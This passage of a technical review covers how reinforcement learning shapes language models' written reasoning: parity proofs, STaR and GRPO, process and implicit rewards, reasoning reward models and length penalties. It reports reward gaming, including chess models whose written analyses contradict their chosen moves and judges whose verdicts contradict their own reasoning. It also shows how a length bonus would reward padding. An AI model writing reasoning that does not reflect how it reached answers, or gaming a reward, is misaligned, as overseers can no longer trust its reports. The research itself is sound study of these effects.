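| Chance of success after starting with 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success after starting with 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Task-advantage ratio of starting with 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Share of all responses that start with 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Share of successful responses that start with 1 | 82% | 11% |
| Success rate before training | 44% | 36% |
| Success rate after long training | 100% | 50% |

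Barzilai and colleagues prove that training that starts below $p=1/3$ ends at a 50% success rate, however long it continues. Someone watching only the success rate would see it rise from 36% to 50% while the model was losing the correct method.

The trap depends on how training weights the two prompts. The proof pools all successful responses, and at $p=0.2$ about 94% of them come from prompt 1, where the wrong method also works. If training instead sampled each prompt until it got a success, as the paper first describes, half of the data would come from prompt 2 and always show the correct method. The model would then escape the trap, although prompt 2 would at first take 25 attempts on average. GRPO falls in between because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt. By the same arithmetic, with large groups, it lowers the threshold from a third to a quarter. So a model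 can learn a shortcut from easy questions that harder questions would have exposed, depending on the balance between the two.

Parity is a case where the ratio gives almost no guidance even though every step is visible. The model goes through $d$ bits in order and either multiplies its running product by the bit or leaves the product unchanged. It has to discover which bits count. Suppose it makes one correct choice and picks all the others at random. Unless every other choice happens to be correct as well, the final product matches the answer half the time, exactly as it would after a wrong choice. The ratio is

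$$\rho=1+\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}.$$

For four bits this is 1.125. For 64 bits it differs from 1 by about $10^{-19}$, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of samples. Models trained to imitate the same running products solved parity, so the benefit there came from the training signal on each product. A model that writes the products but is rewarded only for the outcome gets no such signal.

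The situation improves when most of the other steps are right. If 63 of the 64 choices are correct, the correct choice at the remaining step guarantees success and the wrong one succeeds half the time, so the ratio is 2. In many ordinary tasks, partial progress helps from the start. Barzilai and colleagues model this by having each wrong step multiply the chance of success by a factor below 1. If that factor is one third, the ratio is 3 at every step, no matter how long the trace is.

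For tasks like this they prove convergence. Suppose that every correct choice has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ and every wrong one a ratio below 1, and that this stays true as the model improves. Then the success rate reaches $1-\varepsilon$ with high probability after a number of updates proportional to

$$\Bigl(1+\frac1\alpha\Bigr)\frac{S^2\log(S/m)}{m^2},\qquad m=\min(\varepsilon,p_0),$$

where $S$ is the number of steps and $p_0$ is the starting model's lowest probability of making a correct choice. Doubling the length of the trace therefore takes roughly four times as many updates. The theorem's batch size also grows with $S^2$, so the total number of successful responses it asks for grows with roughly $S^4$. This is an upper limit, and real training may need far fewer, but it is less comfortable than "quadratic" sounds.

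The theory simplifies training by assuming that the skills never change and that the probability of choosing one depends on the position in the trace but not on what the model has written so far. Nobody knows how large the ratios are in a real language model, and Barzilai and colleagues list measuring them as an open problem.

### When does a reward favour thinking at all?

In the cases discussed so far, the model always writes a trace, and the reward only affects which steps it contains. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask why training with a reward would lead a model to write one at all, since thinking earns no reward directly and delays the answer.

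The thought MDP extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states, takes actions and collects rewards. It gives the agent an additional thought state. Ordinary actions change the world and can bring rewards. Thought actions change only the thought state, but each takes a time step, and every step multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. For a language model, the thought state is the trace so far, and the ordinary actions are the tokens of the final answer.

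An optimal agent in this model never thinks, since it could take the same action sooner without thinking. But an agent that is still learning may think. If $v(s,\tau)$ is the reward the agent can expect in state $s$ with thought state $\tau$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, an improvement step chooses a thought that leads to $\tau'$ only if $\gamma v(s,\tau')$ is larger than the value of every ordinary action available now. The agent must therefore already behave better in the new thought state. For example, suppose it would succeed 50% of the time by answering immediately and 80% of the time after one thought. With $\gamma=0.9$, thinking is worth $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, which is more than the 0.5 from answering immediately, so the improvement step chooses to think.

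Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions. In one thought state the agent walks away from the goal, and in the other it walks towards it. After one round of improvement, the agent learned to switch thought states and then walk. After four rounds it walked straight to the goal when it was close, and after ten it had learned the right direct action everywhere and no longer thought at all. Language models may never be able to stop thinking on problems like long multiplication, where training on answers alone fails to produce a good direct answer.

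An experiment tested whether language models meet the condition by giving 11 open models 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers. In one version, the model had to complete the sum immediately. In the other, the prompt also contained the partial sums. Accuracy was at most 7% without the partial sums and ranged from 29% to 96% with them. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 96%, and Llama-2-7b from 0% to 49%.

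The researchers calculated the partial sums labelled "thinking" themselves, and the last expression in the prompt left only one addition to do. The experiment therefore shows that a correct trace helps these models, but not that they would write one. Another of the paper's results suggests how often they would need to write one. Thinking makes it easier to find rewards by trial and error if the chance of entering the better thought state, multiplied by the chance of success there, exceeds the chance of success without it. For Qwen2.5-7B, writing correct partial sums on a little over 5% of attempts would be enough. That is a low requirement for a model pretrained on worked arithmetic, which fits DeepSeek-AI's report that R1-Zero's traces grew under outcome rewards without prior imitation. Hanna and Corrado did not run reinforcement learning on the sums.

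The experiment used a simulated grid of 5 by 5 cells. Besides moving, the agent could output the letters A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. In pretraining, a small transformer imitated an agent that output A before walking to the lower right corner and B before walking to the upper left. The letter C never appeared in this training data. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the transformer for a new task, labelled C, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left.

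The pretrained agent quickly learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. A pretrained agent that could not output letters learned much more slowly. It learned that two or three moves downwards also triggered the habit of walking to the lower right, so its ordinary actions partly replaced the letters. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters. The letters were useful because imitation had already linked them to behaviour, and the agent only had to learn from the reward when to use them.

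### What makes a step scorable?

To use a process reward, one has to locate the steps and judge them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which the process reward model gives a score at the end of each step, which it recognises by a separator such as a blank line.

Judging a step is harder than locating it. Human labels are expensive, so many researchers estimate them by having a model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, calculate that sampling eight continuations for each of ten steps takes 80 responses to label one trace. The labels are also noisy. One common rule counts a step as good if any continuation succeeds, which overrates bad steps when a continuation happens to recover from the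 error. Another uses the share of continuations that succeed, which underrates good steps on problems the model can rarely finish. Such labels would be useless on hidden parity, because continuations from a correct product and from a wrong one succeed about equally often.

Some steps also have no clear value of their own. A wrong attempt, for example, can be useful if it rules out a possibility. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which an evaluator checked every claim in a trace. This was resource-intensive and gave inconsistent results, perhaps because the evaluator treated tentative steps as errors even though the model later corrected them. Checking a short summary of the trace worked better. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), DeepSeek-AI found that the benefits of process reward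 models did not justify the resources they required in large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Claims that a program can check

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoid learned judges by making the trace easy to parse. They call the method verifiable process supervision. The model first imitates synthetic traces with a fixed layout, so that each kind of claim always appears in the same form. During reinforcement learning, a program then extracts the claims, checks them against known facts and adds their scores to the reward:

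$$R=R_{\text{form}}+R_{\text{acc}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the score for one kind of claim, $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards the final answer, and $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the layout. The weights $w_k$ shift during training towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong most often.

The main test was choosing chess moves. The synthetic traces came from 10,000 positions that Stockfish, a strong chess program, had analysed. Each trace lists three candidate moves with what each captures, how play is predicted to continue and the estimated chance of winning, then names the best move. The table compares models after imitation alone, after imitation and GRPO with a reward for the move only, and after the full method. An answer is consistent if the chosen move has the highest estimated chance of winning in the trace.

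| Model and training | Best move found | Error in winning chances | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move reward only | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move and claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move reward only | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
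| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move and claims | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

With the move reward alone, both models played far better but wrote worse analyses. One model's error was 73 points, even though writing "50%" every time would have kept it to 50 at most. In more than two thirds of positions, that model also chose a move it had rated below another, so it must have found good moves without relying on the comparison it wrote down.

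Rewarding the claims improved the traces but barely changed how often the models found the best move. The same happened with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K: accuracy was 76.0% with an outcome reward alone and 76.3% when the claims were also rewarded, while the share of correct arithmetic claims rose from 66% to 91% and consistency rose from 62% to 89%. In these experiments, process rewards made the traces sounder but weren't needed to teach the answers.

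Some of the improvement is expected because the method rewards the same properties that the test measures. Kim and colleagues also had three language models rate the chess traces, and at equal accuracy these judges rated traces from the full method higher (3.4 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale for Qwen3-8B). But the other model in that comparison had skipped the imitation stage, so the layout of the traces may explain part of the preference. The method also needs a trustworthy source for every claim, which is available for chess and arithmetic but not for most subjects.

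### Similarity to an expert's steps

Where no program can check a step, a worked solution can serve as the standard. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split an expert's solution into steps and turn each into a small exercise. The model sees the question and the expert's earlier steps. It writes whatever private reasoning it likes, followed by its own version of the next step. The reward is the similarity between that step and the expert's,

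$$R=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the amount of text in matching blocks and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The private reasoning gets no score, so the model can develop its own style of thinking.

This measure is crude. If the expert wrote "3x = 12" and the model writes "3x = 15", six of the seven characters match, and the wrong step scores 0.86. If the model goes straight to "x = 4", which is correct, it scores 0.67. But the measure nearly always gives some signal, because even when all of a model's attempts at a hard problem fail, some will resemble the expert's step more than others.

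Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, the set of 1,000 difficult questions with long traces, and tested it on four sets of competition and university-level mathematics problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitation of the full traces | 16.6 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Outcome reward, starting from partly solved problems | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
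| Similarity step by step | 27.6 |
| Step by step, without filtering | 24.7 |
| Step by step, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

Imitation seriously harmed the student model's performance, which suggests that the traces did not suit it. Rewarding step-by-step similarity improved the model by 3 points, although the paper's seven individual scores for this method average 26.9, not the reported 27.6. Either average is only slightly higher than the result of training with an outcome reward from partly solved problems. That method starts near the end of the expert's solution and moves the starting point back, so the model has only a few choices to make at first. As in the parity example with 63 correct choices, each remaining choice then matters more to the outcome.

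The gain also depended on discarding exercises during training if all the model's attempts at them scored about the same. When Deng and colleagues kept those exercises, the model scored no better than before training.

In software engineering, the results look stronger. Each step is a command the agent runs, and 5,000 expert runs gave 134,000 exercises. When the researchers told the model which files to edit, it fixed 14.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, up from 5.8% before training. SWE-Gym-7B, an earlier model that learned by imitation from the same starting point, fixed 8.4%. When the model had to find the files itself, it fixed 8.6%, compared with 3.2% before training and 4.2% for SWE-Gym-7B. But SWE-Gym-7B comes from another group and an earlier data set, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the reward.

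### Step scores without step labels

PRIME, the method from Cui and colleagues' paper on implicit rewards, builds on Yuan and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained only on final results can also score individual tokens if the reward has a particular form. It doesn't need a step checker or an expert's solution.

The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and its score for a response $y$ compares the probability it gives that response with the probability from a fixed reference model:

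$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Training raises $r(y)$ for correct responses and lowers it for incorrect ones, using only the final result as the label. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits $r(y)$ into one term per token, which serves as that token's reward. With $\beta=0.05$, a token scores about 0.035 if the reward model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and about −0.069 if it assigns a quarter of that probability.

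Yuan and colleagues also show what the running total means. The sum of the terms up to token $t$ equals

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r(y)/\beta}\bigr],$$

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model might continue from that point. It is a kind of expected final reward, and a token's score is the change it makes to this expectation. The sampling method estimates something similar by generating the continuations, at about 39 times the computing cost in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Adding step labels to their reward model brought no further improvement.

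The equation holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, so it does not guarantee that the token scores are useful. They are useful only if their total predicts success on new responses. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work finding that such token-level rewards fit their training data as well as explicit ones do but often generalise poorly. PRIME reduces this risk by continuing to train the reward model on the newest responses. This also makes it harder for the main model to exploit the reward model's old mistakes.

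In each round, the main model answers a batch of questions, a program marks the answers, and the reward model scores the tokens and learns from the marks. The main model then learns from the token scores and marks combined. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cui and colleagues found PRIME 2.5 times as sample-efficient as an outcome reward alone. After 240 training steps, the model averaged 41.0 on their benchmarks, compared with 36.9 without the token scores. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME applies only to tasks with a right-or-wrong result.

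PRIME's scores reflect whether a step tends to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is true. In the parity trace whose two errors cancel, a checker would mark down the wrong third product, but PRIME might not if traces with that error usually ended in a correct answer. It would probably not have prevented the false statements of winning chances in the chess traces either, since those did not stop the models from finding good moves.

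### Should a reward model write out its reasoning?

A reward model is usually a language model too, so its reasoning can also be written or unwritten. *RightDiff* (2026) divides current designs into general models prompted to compare two responses, scalar reward models and generative reward models. A scalar model computes a score directly from its activations. A generative model writes a judgement before its verdict. Depending on the design, it is also called a generative verifier or a reasoning reward model. If training needs a number, one can use the log-probability of the verdict token after the written judgement (*Reward Auditor*, 2025).

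Developers can train a generative reward model much like any other reasoning model. *Libra* (2025) argues that judging has a checkable answer when the better response is already known, so an outcome reward can teach a judge to reason. RM-R1, a widely used family of such judges, includes versions built on ordinary models and others built on models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's traces. *StepWiser* (2025) applies the idea to process rewards, training a judge to reason in writing about each chunk of a trace before scoring it. Both the written reasoning and the reinforcement learning contributed to the judge's accuracy.

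The cleanest evidence that writing out steps helps comes from testing the same model with and without them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges, with thinking turned on and off. At every size, thinking gave the highest accuracy on ordinary chat, difficult chat and reasoning questions, and took 1.3 to 2.9 times the computation. Showing the models seven worked examples instead took 7 to 10 times the computation and helped less.

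Judges that reason in writing have mixed results against trained scalar models. In *Think Twice* (2025), a scalar model with 70 billion parameters had the top score, 95.1, on RewardBench, an older test. It scored only 70.9 and 70.5 on two tests that depend more on noticing subtle errors, behind reasoning-focused models. But JudgeLRM-7B, a small judge that reasons in writing, averaged 64.3 over the three tests, below even the weaker scalar models. So a small model may judge better with written reasoning than without it and still do worse than a scalar model trained to judge. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), generative models do better on kinds of data that were not in their training. This matters because the model being trained with these rewards keeps producing new kinds of response.

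*OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-use agents, which operate software through its ordinary interface. Letting the judges reason more, with a higher thinking setting, improved the weakest one by a few points but barely helped the best ones. Running the same judge twice on the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. The judges also tended to fail on the same difficult runs, so a majority vote among the top three was only about a point better than the best one alone.

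Training a judge on its verdicts raises the credit problem again. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that judges trained only to pick the better response did not learn to check reliably whether code was correct. Their verdicts improved, especially on difficult questions, when they were also rewarded for agreeing with human reasons. When only the reasons were rewarded, the judges began to give verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. In the chess experiments, rewarding the claims improved the traces but barely changed the answers. The judges' verdicts did improve, perhaps because comparing two programs well depends more on checking them.

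Written judgements are slow to generate when training needs millions of them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects two measurements in which a generative reward model took about five times as long as a scalar one. In one of them, it took 92.5 seconds per thousand samples instead of 18.7. RM-R1 writes about 900 tokens per judgement, while a direct judge writes one. The survey recommends using a faster model for most cases and the generative model for uncertain or important ones.

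*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines both in one reward model, which gives a verdict with its first token and writes out its reasoning only if its confidence is low. This saves the most computation when the quick verdicts are well calibrated. If the reward model is confidently wrong, it skips the reasoning that might have caught the mistake, and a model trained against it will be rewarded for the responses it wrongly favors.

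## How does reinforcement learning change traces that were learned by imitation?

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already write traces, and it often makes them longer, as DeepSeek-AI saw with R1-Zero. Longer traces let a model compute more, which explains why they are useful, but Tsilivis and colleagues object that this does not explain how training leads a model to write them. They propose a mechanism that works even on parity, where the model's depth is not what makes the task hard. If the training data contain a few long traces among many bare answers, the model learns to produce both, and reinforcement learning then makes whichever succeeds more often more frequent.

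### Long traces and bare answers in one data set

In the experiments, each question is a list of $d$ random bits, and the answer is the parity of all of them, so the model doesn't have to discover which bits count. A share $p$ of the training examples list every running product, and the rest give only the answer. This mixture crudely represents text on the internet, where worked solutions are much rarer than answers.

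Small transformers trained on this mixture by imitation learned the long traces quickly. With 50 bits they never learned to compute the bare answers, for the reasons that make parity hard to learn from answers alone, so they guessed. But they did learn how common each form was. When the researchers sampled responses, the model wrote a long trace with probability $p$. Those traces were correct, and the guesses were correct half the time, which gives an accuracy of

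$$p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}.$$

For $p=0.25$ that is 62.5%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, gave a very different result. Both forms begin with a 1 or a −1. A long trace begins with the first bit of the question, and a bare answer matches that bit half the time by chance. To a model that cannot compute the parity, the first bit is therefore the likelier opening token, with probability $(1+p)/2$. Having written it, the model may be at the start of a long trace or at the end of a bare answer. The probabilities are

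$$\Pr(\text{continue})=\frac{p}{(1+p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p},\qquad \Pr(\text{stop})=\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

Stopping is more likely when $2p<1-p$, that is, when $p<1/3$. The model then copies the first bit of the question, stops, and is right half the time. The experiments matched this closely. With 25 bits, greedy accuracy at the end of training switched from chance to perfect at around $p=1/3$. With 50 bits and $p=0.25$, it was still at chance after more than 10 million examples. A quarter of that model's sampled responses were perfect solutions, but someone who tested it only with greedy decoding would conclude that it had learned nothing.

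### How the reward changes the proportions

The simplest reinforcement learning method in the study is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It samples responses, throws away the wrong ones, trains on the rest by imitation, and repeats. Suppose the model writes 1,000 responses with $p=0.10$. The 100 long traces are all correct, and so are about 450 of the 900 guesses. Long traces therefore make up 100 of the 550 responses that remain, or 18%. In general, the new share is

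$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The next round starts from $p'$ as long as the model still reproduces the proportions in its training data and still cannot compute the bare answers.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of long traces | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Odds of a long trace | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Accuracy when sampling | 55% | 59% | 65% | 74% |
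| Accuracy of greedy decoding | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The odds of a long trace double every round because a long trace succeeds twice as often as a guess. This factor of two is the task-advantage ratio defined by Barzilai and colleagues. Greedy decoding switches to long traces once the odds pass 1 to 2, which takes only 9 rounds if one trace in a thousand is long at the start, and 19 if one in a million is. The model's ability to write running products does not change, but sampled accuracy improves gradually and greedy accuracy jumps from chance to perfect in a single round.

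With 50 bits and $p=0.25$, STaR, GRPO and the older method REINFORCE all raised greedy accuracy from chance to 100%, usually after very few samples. The typical response grew from 1 token to 50. The exceptions mostly involved starting reinforcement learning too early. From an early checkpoint, GRPO could lengthen responses without making them correct. With $p=0.05$, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 steps of imitation and worked more often after 50,000. STaR was also unstable when the researchers rewarded only the final answer and sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

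With 11 or 12 bits, models trained by imitation alone sometimes learned to compute the bare answer if they trained long enough, so reinforcement learning was not strictly necessary. The number of examples that reinforcement learning saved appeared to grow exponentially from 6 bits to 12, although only one of the three runs at 12 bits contributed to that estimate.

### The two theorems

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the mechanism works for a simpler learner made up of one linear predictor for each output position, plus one that determines whether the output stops after the first token. From the second position on, each predictor takes as input the text so far and the product of the latest token with each bit of the question.

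The first theorem covers imitation with $p$ below 3/4. After a number of gradient steps that is polynomial in $d$, $1/p$ and $1/\varepsilon$, with high probability,

$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{correct long trace})-p\bigr|\lesssim\varepsilon,\qquad \Bigl|\Pr(\text{correct bare answer})-\frac{1-p}{2}\Bigr|\lesssim\varepsilon,$$

where $\lesssim$ allows for a constant factor. Greedy decoding produces the first bit alone if $p<1/3$, and the full correct trace otherwise.

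The second theorem starts from such a model with $p<1/3$ and $\varepsilon$ small compared with $p$, and applies STaR. After

$$n^\star=O\!\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

rounds, each with a polynomial number of gradient steps, greedy decoding writes the full correct trace for every input. Along the way, the share of long traces follows $p'=2p/(1+p)$, up to small errors. Taken together, the theorems show that the model can learn parity in polynomial time even if long traces become rarer as $d$ grows, provided that they don't become exponentially rare.

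Theorem 2 assumes the stricter reward, which checks every running product as well as the outcome. The transformer experiments suggest that the choice of reward makes little difference to GRPO, which succeeded with both.

### Multiplication and school mathematics

Parity is unusual because half of all guesses are right. To test the mechanism on a task where a bare guess almost never succeeds, the researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch on multiplication, with the full working of the school method in a share $p$ of the examples. If a model has learned to write out the working, practically every correct response will include it, so a single round of filtering for correctness should remove nearly all responses without it.

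With $p$ at 0.1 or 0.25, greedy accuracy could stay near 0% throughout imitation and then rise to 100% under GRPO. The threshold for greedy decoding was close to 1/2 instead of 1/3, probably because the two forms differ in their first token: a bare answer opens with a marker, and the working opens with a digit. Guesses therefore cannot help make the long form's first token the most likely one, whereas in parity they do.

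The hardest setting was seven-digit factors with $p=0.1$. None of the three runs learned the long form by imitation, even after up to 38 hours of training. Reinforcement learning then failed too, because there were no correct traces to reward.

Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on half of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ran GRPO on the other half. Here, too, $p$ is the share of examples that keep their trace. Three sentences in the paper give it as the share that lose their trace, but the results don't make sense under that definition. With $p=0.05$, longer imitation raised both accuracy and response length, but accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full traces. GRPO quickly closed this gap from every checkpoint, including the one after a single pass through the data.

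A sample from the start of that last run shows how little useful reasoning there was for the reward to reinforce. The model gave 32 responses to a question about the ages of Peter and Harriet, and most put a few words of filler in the thinking section before guessing. Only one guess was right, and its thinking section read "could not solve the problem". GRPO would have reinforced those words. Such accidents average out over many questions, and by the end of training the model consistently wrote out its working.

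Accuracy and response length kept rising after the model had caught up with full-trace imitation, and the responses no longer resembled the GSM8K traces. The researchers suspect that in the first, steep phase the model recovers what it learned by imitation, and that it later draws on other reasoning from pretraining. They also ran a version with MATH, a harder dataset, but could not separate the two sources well because the Llama models had probably been trained on much of it before release.

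### When imitation removes the traces

In an experiment with conversational models, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect and shortened the written reasoning almost to nothing. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, built a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can train assistants against it. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, which writes long traces, and trained it on 21.2 million examples of what human users wrote next. Chat logs don't record what people were thinking, so these examples had no traces, and they turned off the model's thinking mode for this stage.

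To restore the model's reasoning, they fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. These reports served as traces. The last training stage was reinforcement learning. The table gives results on MISTAKES, one of the 23 data sets in their main test suite.

| Model | Accuracy | Median words before the answer |
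|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 60.7% | 540 |
| After training on messages only | 25.7% | 56 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 36.0% | 1 |
| The same model with thinking turned on | 36.0% | 1 |
| With reported thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 583 |

The original model (first row) already scored 60.7% with traces of about the same length, so most of the gap between 36.0% and 63.0% is not a new gain. The reported thoughts mainly restored an ability that the earlier training had suppressed. The scale of the training fits this reading, since 45 minutes of fine-tuning on the thoughts at a very low learning rate seems too little to teach a new way of reasoning.

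A possible difference in training also makes it hard to attribute the gap to the thoughts alone. The final model went through reinforcement learning with thinking on and had to write at least four tokens of reasoning. If the other model trained with thinking off, as in the earlier stage, it could not have relearned its traces. MISTAKES may be an extreme case, since in a separate comparison over the whole suite, reasoning during reinforcement learning added only 1.5 points for this model and 1.8 for a smaller one.

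In the parity experiments, rare long traces became common because they led to correct answers. Here, accuracy improved by 10 points while the remaining traces fell from 56 words to one, so the shortened traces were probably no longer helping the model to answer. An outcome reward doesn't preserve written reasoning that no longer affects the result.

### When traces stay short

Outcome rewards can also raise accuracy without changing response length much. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on GSM8K answers without traces ($p=0$). Reinforcement learning then succeeded from only two checkpoints, and the responses did not get longer in either case. The model must have relied on something from pretraining. When 1% of the examples included traces, responses got longer from all but two checkpoints, and accuracy from those two levelled off at a low value.

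An outcome reward removes responses that fail, but it does not favor one kind of response over another if both always succeed. In a 15-bit variation on the parity task, 10% of the examples contained the full trace, 10% contained a partial trace that skips every other product, and the rest contained only the answer. Partial traces are harder to learn because each step combines two new bits. After 5,000 steps of imitation, the model had learned only the full traces, and reinforcement learning made it write almost nothing else. After 50,000 steps, it had learned both kinds, and reinforcement learning produced a perfectly accurate model that used both.

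The GRPO formula can itself introduce a bias in response length. The version that Tsilivis and colleagues use divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a failed response of 1,000 tokens pushes down each of its tokens only a tenth as hard as a failed response of 100 tokens. This favours long responses among failures and short ones among successes. When a model fails most of the time, this alone could make its traces longer.

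### Rewards and penalties for length

A developer who wants shorter traces can subtract something for length. Tsilivis and colleagues tried this on the task with partial traces, using the reward

$$r=\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct answer}\}-0.4\,\frac{\text{length}}{d}.$$

Reinforcement learning worked as intended when it started after 50,000 steps of imitation, producing an accurate and brief model, but training failed when it started after 5,000 steps. The expected rewards for 15 bits help explain the difference.

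| Response | Tokens | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace, learned | 15 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Partial trace, learned | 8 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Partial trace, not yet learned | 8 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Bare guess | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The partial trace is clearly best in the later checkpoint, but the earlier one has not learned it, which is how the researchers explain the failure. This explains why the model could not become both brief and accurate, but not why it did worse than without the penalty, since a correct full trace still earns more than a guess. However, the penalty cuts that advantage from 0.50 to 0.13, so guessing earns just as much if 13% of full traces end in a wrong answer. A model at that stage could easily make that many mistakes, and it would then learn to stop writing its steps before it had become good at them.

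A bonus for length would cause the opposite problem. If the penalty were turned into a bonus of the same size, a response of 15 tokens would earn an extra 0.4 whether its products were right or wrong. A full-length response of nonsense would earn 0.90 on average and a bare guess 0.53, so a model that had not learned the steps would learn to write padding. Neither a bonus nor a penalty can make a model's steps correct. A penalty helps once the model has a shorter method that works, but it does harm if applied before then.

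### Smaller steps and fewer detours

A longer trace may contain more steps, smaller steps or more mistakes and corrections, so length alone doesn't show how the reasoning has changed. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, could distinguish these because they generated every demonstration themselves. Their models are image generators that never handle text tokens. The question appears as writing on a canvas, and the model redraws the canvas frame by frame, adding intermediate results until it fills in the answer, so a frame corresponds to a written step. Language models may or may not behave the same way, but the training methods are closely related.

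In one task, models learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions from demonstrations that performed one, two or three operations per frame, with the number chosen at random. GRPO rewarded correct answers, with a little partial credit for correct characters and nothing for length. The average solution grew from 3.34 to 4.53 frames in a model with 33 million parameters and from 3.36 to 4.01 in one with 130 million. Further imitation training with the same amount of compute left the average between 3.3 and 3.4 frames.

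The models had learned to do less in each frame and made fewer errors as a result. Suppose a frame with one operation is correct 98% of the time and a frame with two operations 92% of the time. Splitting the two operations into separate frames then succeeds 96% of the time, so an outcome reward will gradually favour splitting them. The parity mixture showed the same kind of selection, but here it acts on the size of a single step. On word problems, GRPO raised the larger model's accuracy from 23.7% to 84.6%, while further imitation reached 39.0% at most.

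Reinforcement learning also removed detours. In tasks where the model had to paint a certain region, half of the demonstrations first marked the wrong region and corrected it in the next frame, but after training the model no longer did this. For these tasks, Chu and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem instead of using GRPO, kept the correct ones with the fewest frames, and trained on those. If half of a model's solutions are direct and all of them are correct, a set of eight contains a direct one more than 99% of the time, so this selection immediately removes nearly every detour from the training data. The test also counted a problem as solved only if the model used the fewest possible frames. The result shows that a model can drop detours when training selects for brevity, but it does not show whether an outcome reward alone would remove them.

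Keeping only the shortest correct solutions is safe when shortcuts rarely succeed. On the parity mixture with $p=0.25$, it would eliminate the long traces, because about 98% of groups of eight would include a bare answer that was correct by luck, and that answer would always be the shortest. In a task that required adding two numbers read from a drawing, Chu and colleagues kept a solution only if both numbers were also right, which guards against this kind of luck.

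Detours can be useful, because a model that searches for a solution needs some way to abandon a bad attempt. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) varied the amount of backtracking in the demonstrations that models imitated before reinforcement learning, using puzzles such as Sudoku and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). Demonstrations with backtracking generally made the later training better and more stable, and puzzles with more possibilities to search needed more backtracking. Whether the demonstrations reached correct answers made little difference, much as the maze models could learn from traces belonging to other mazes. In such puzzles, imitation seems to teach the model to try something, check it and go back when it fails, and reinforcement learning then improves how the model uses this habit.

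### Fewer ways to solve each problem

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) compared the variety of traces from pretrained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the variety from versions trained by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. Each model answered every problem 256 times, and a program grouped responses that shared much of their wording. The table shows the average number of groups per problem for the 1.5B models on three sets of competition problems, with correct responses before the slash and incorrect ones after it.

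| Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
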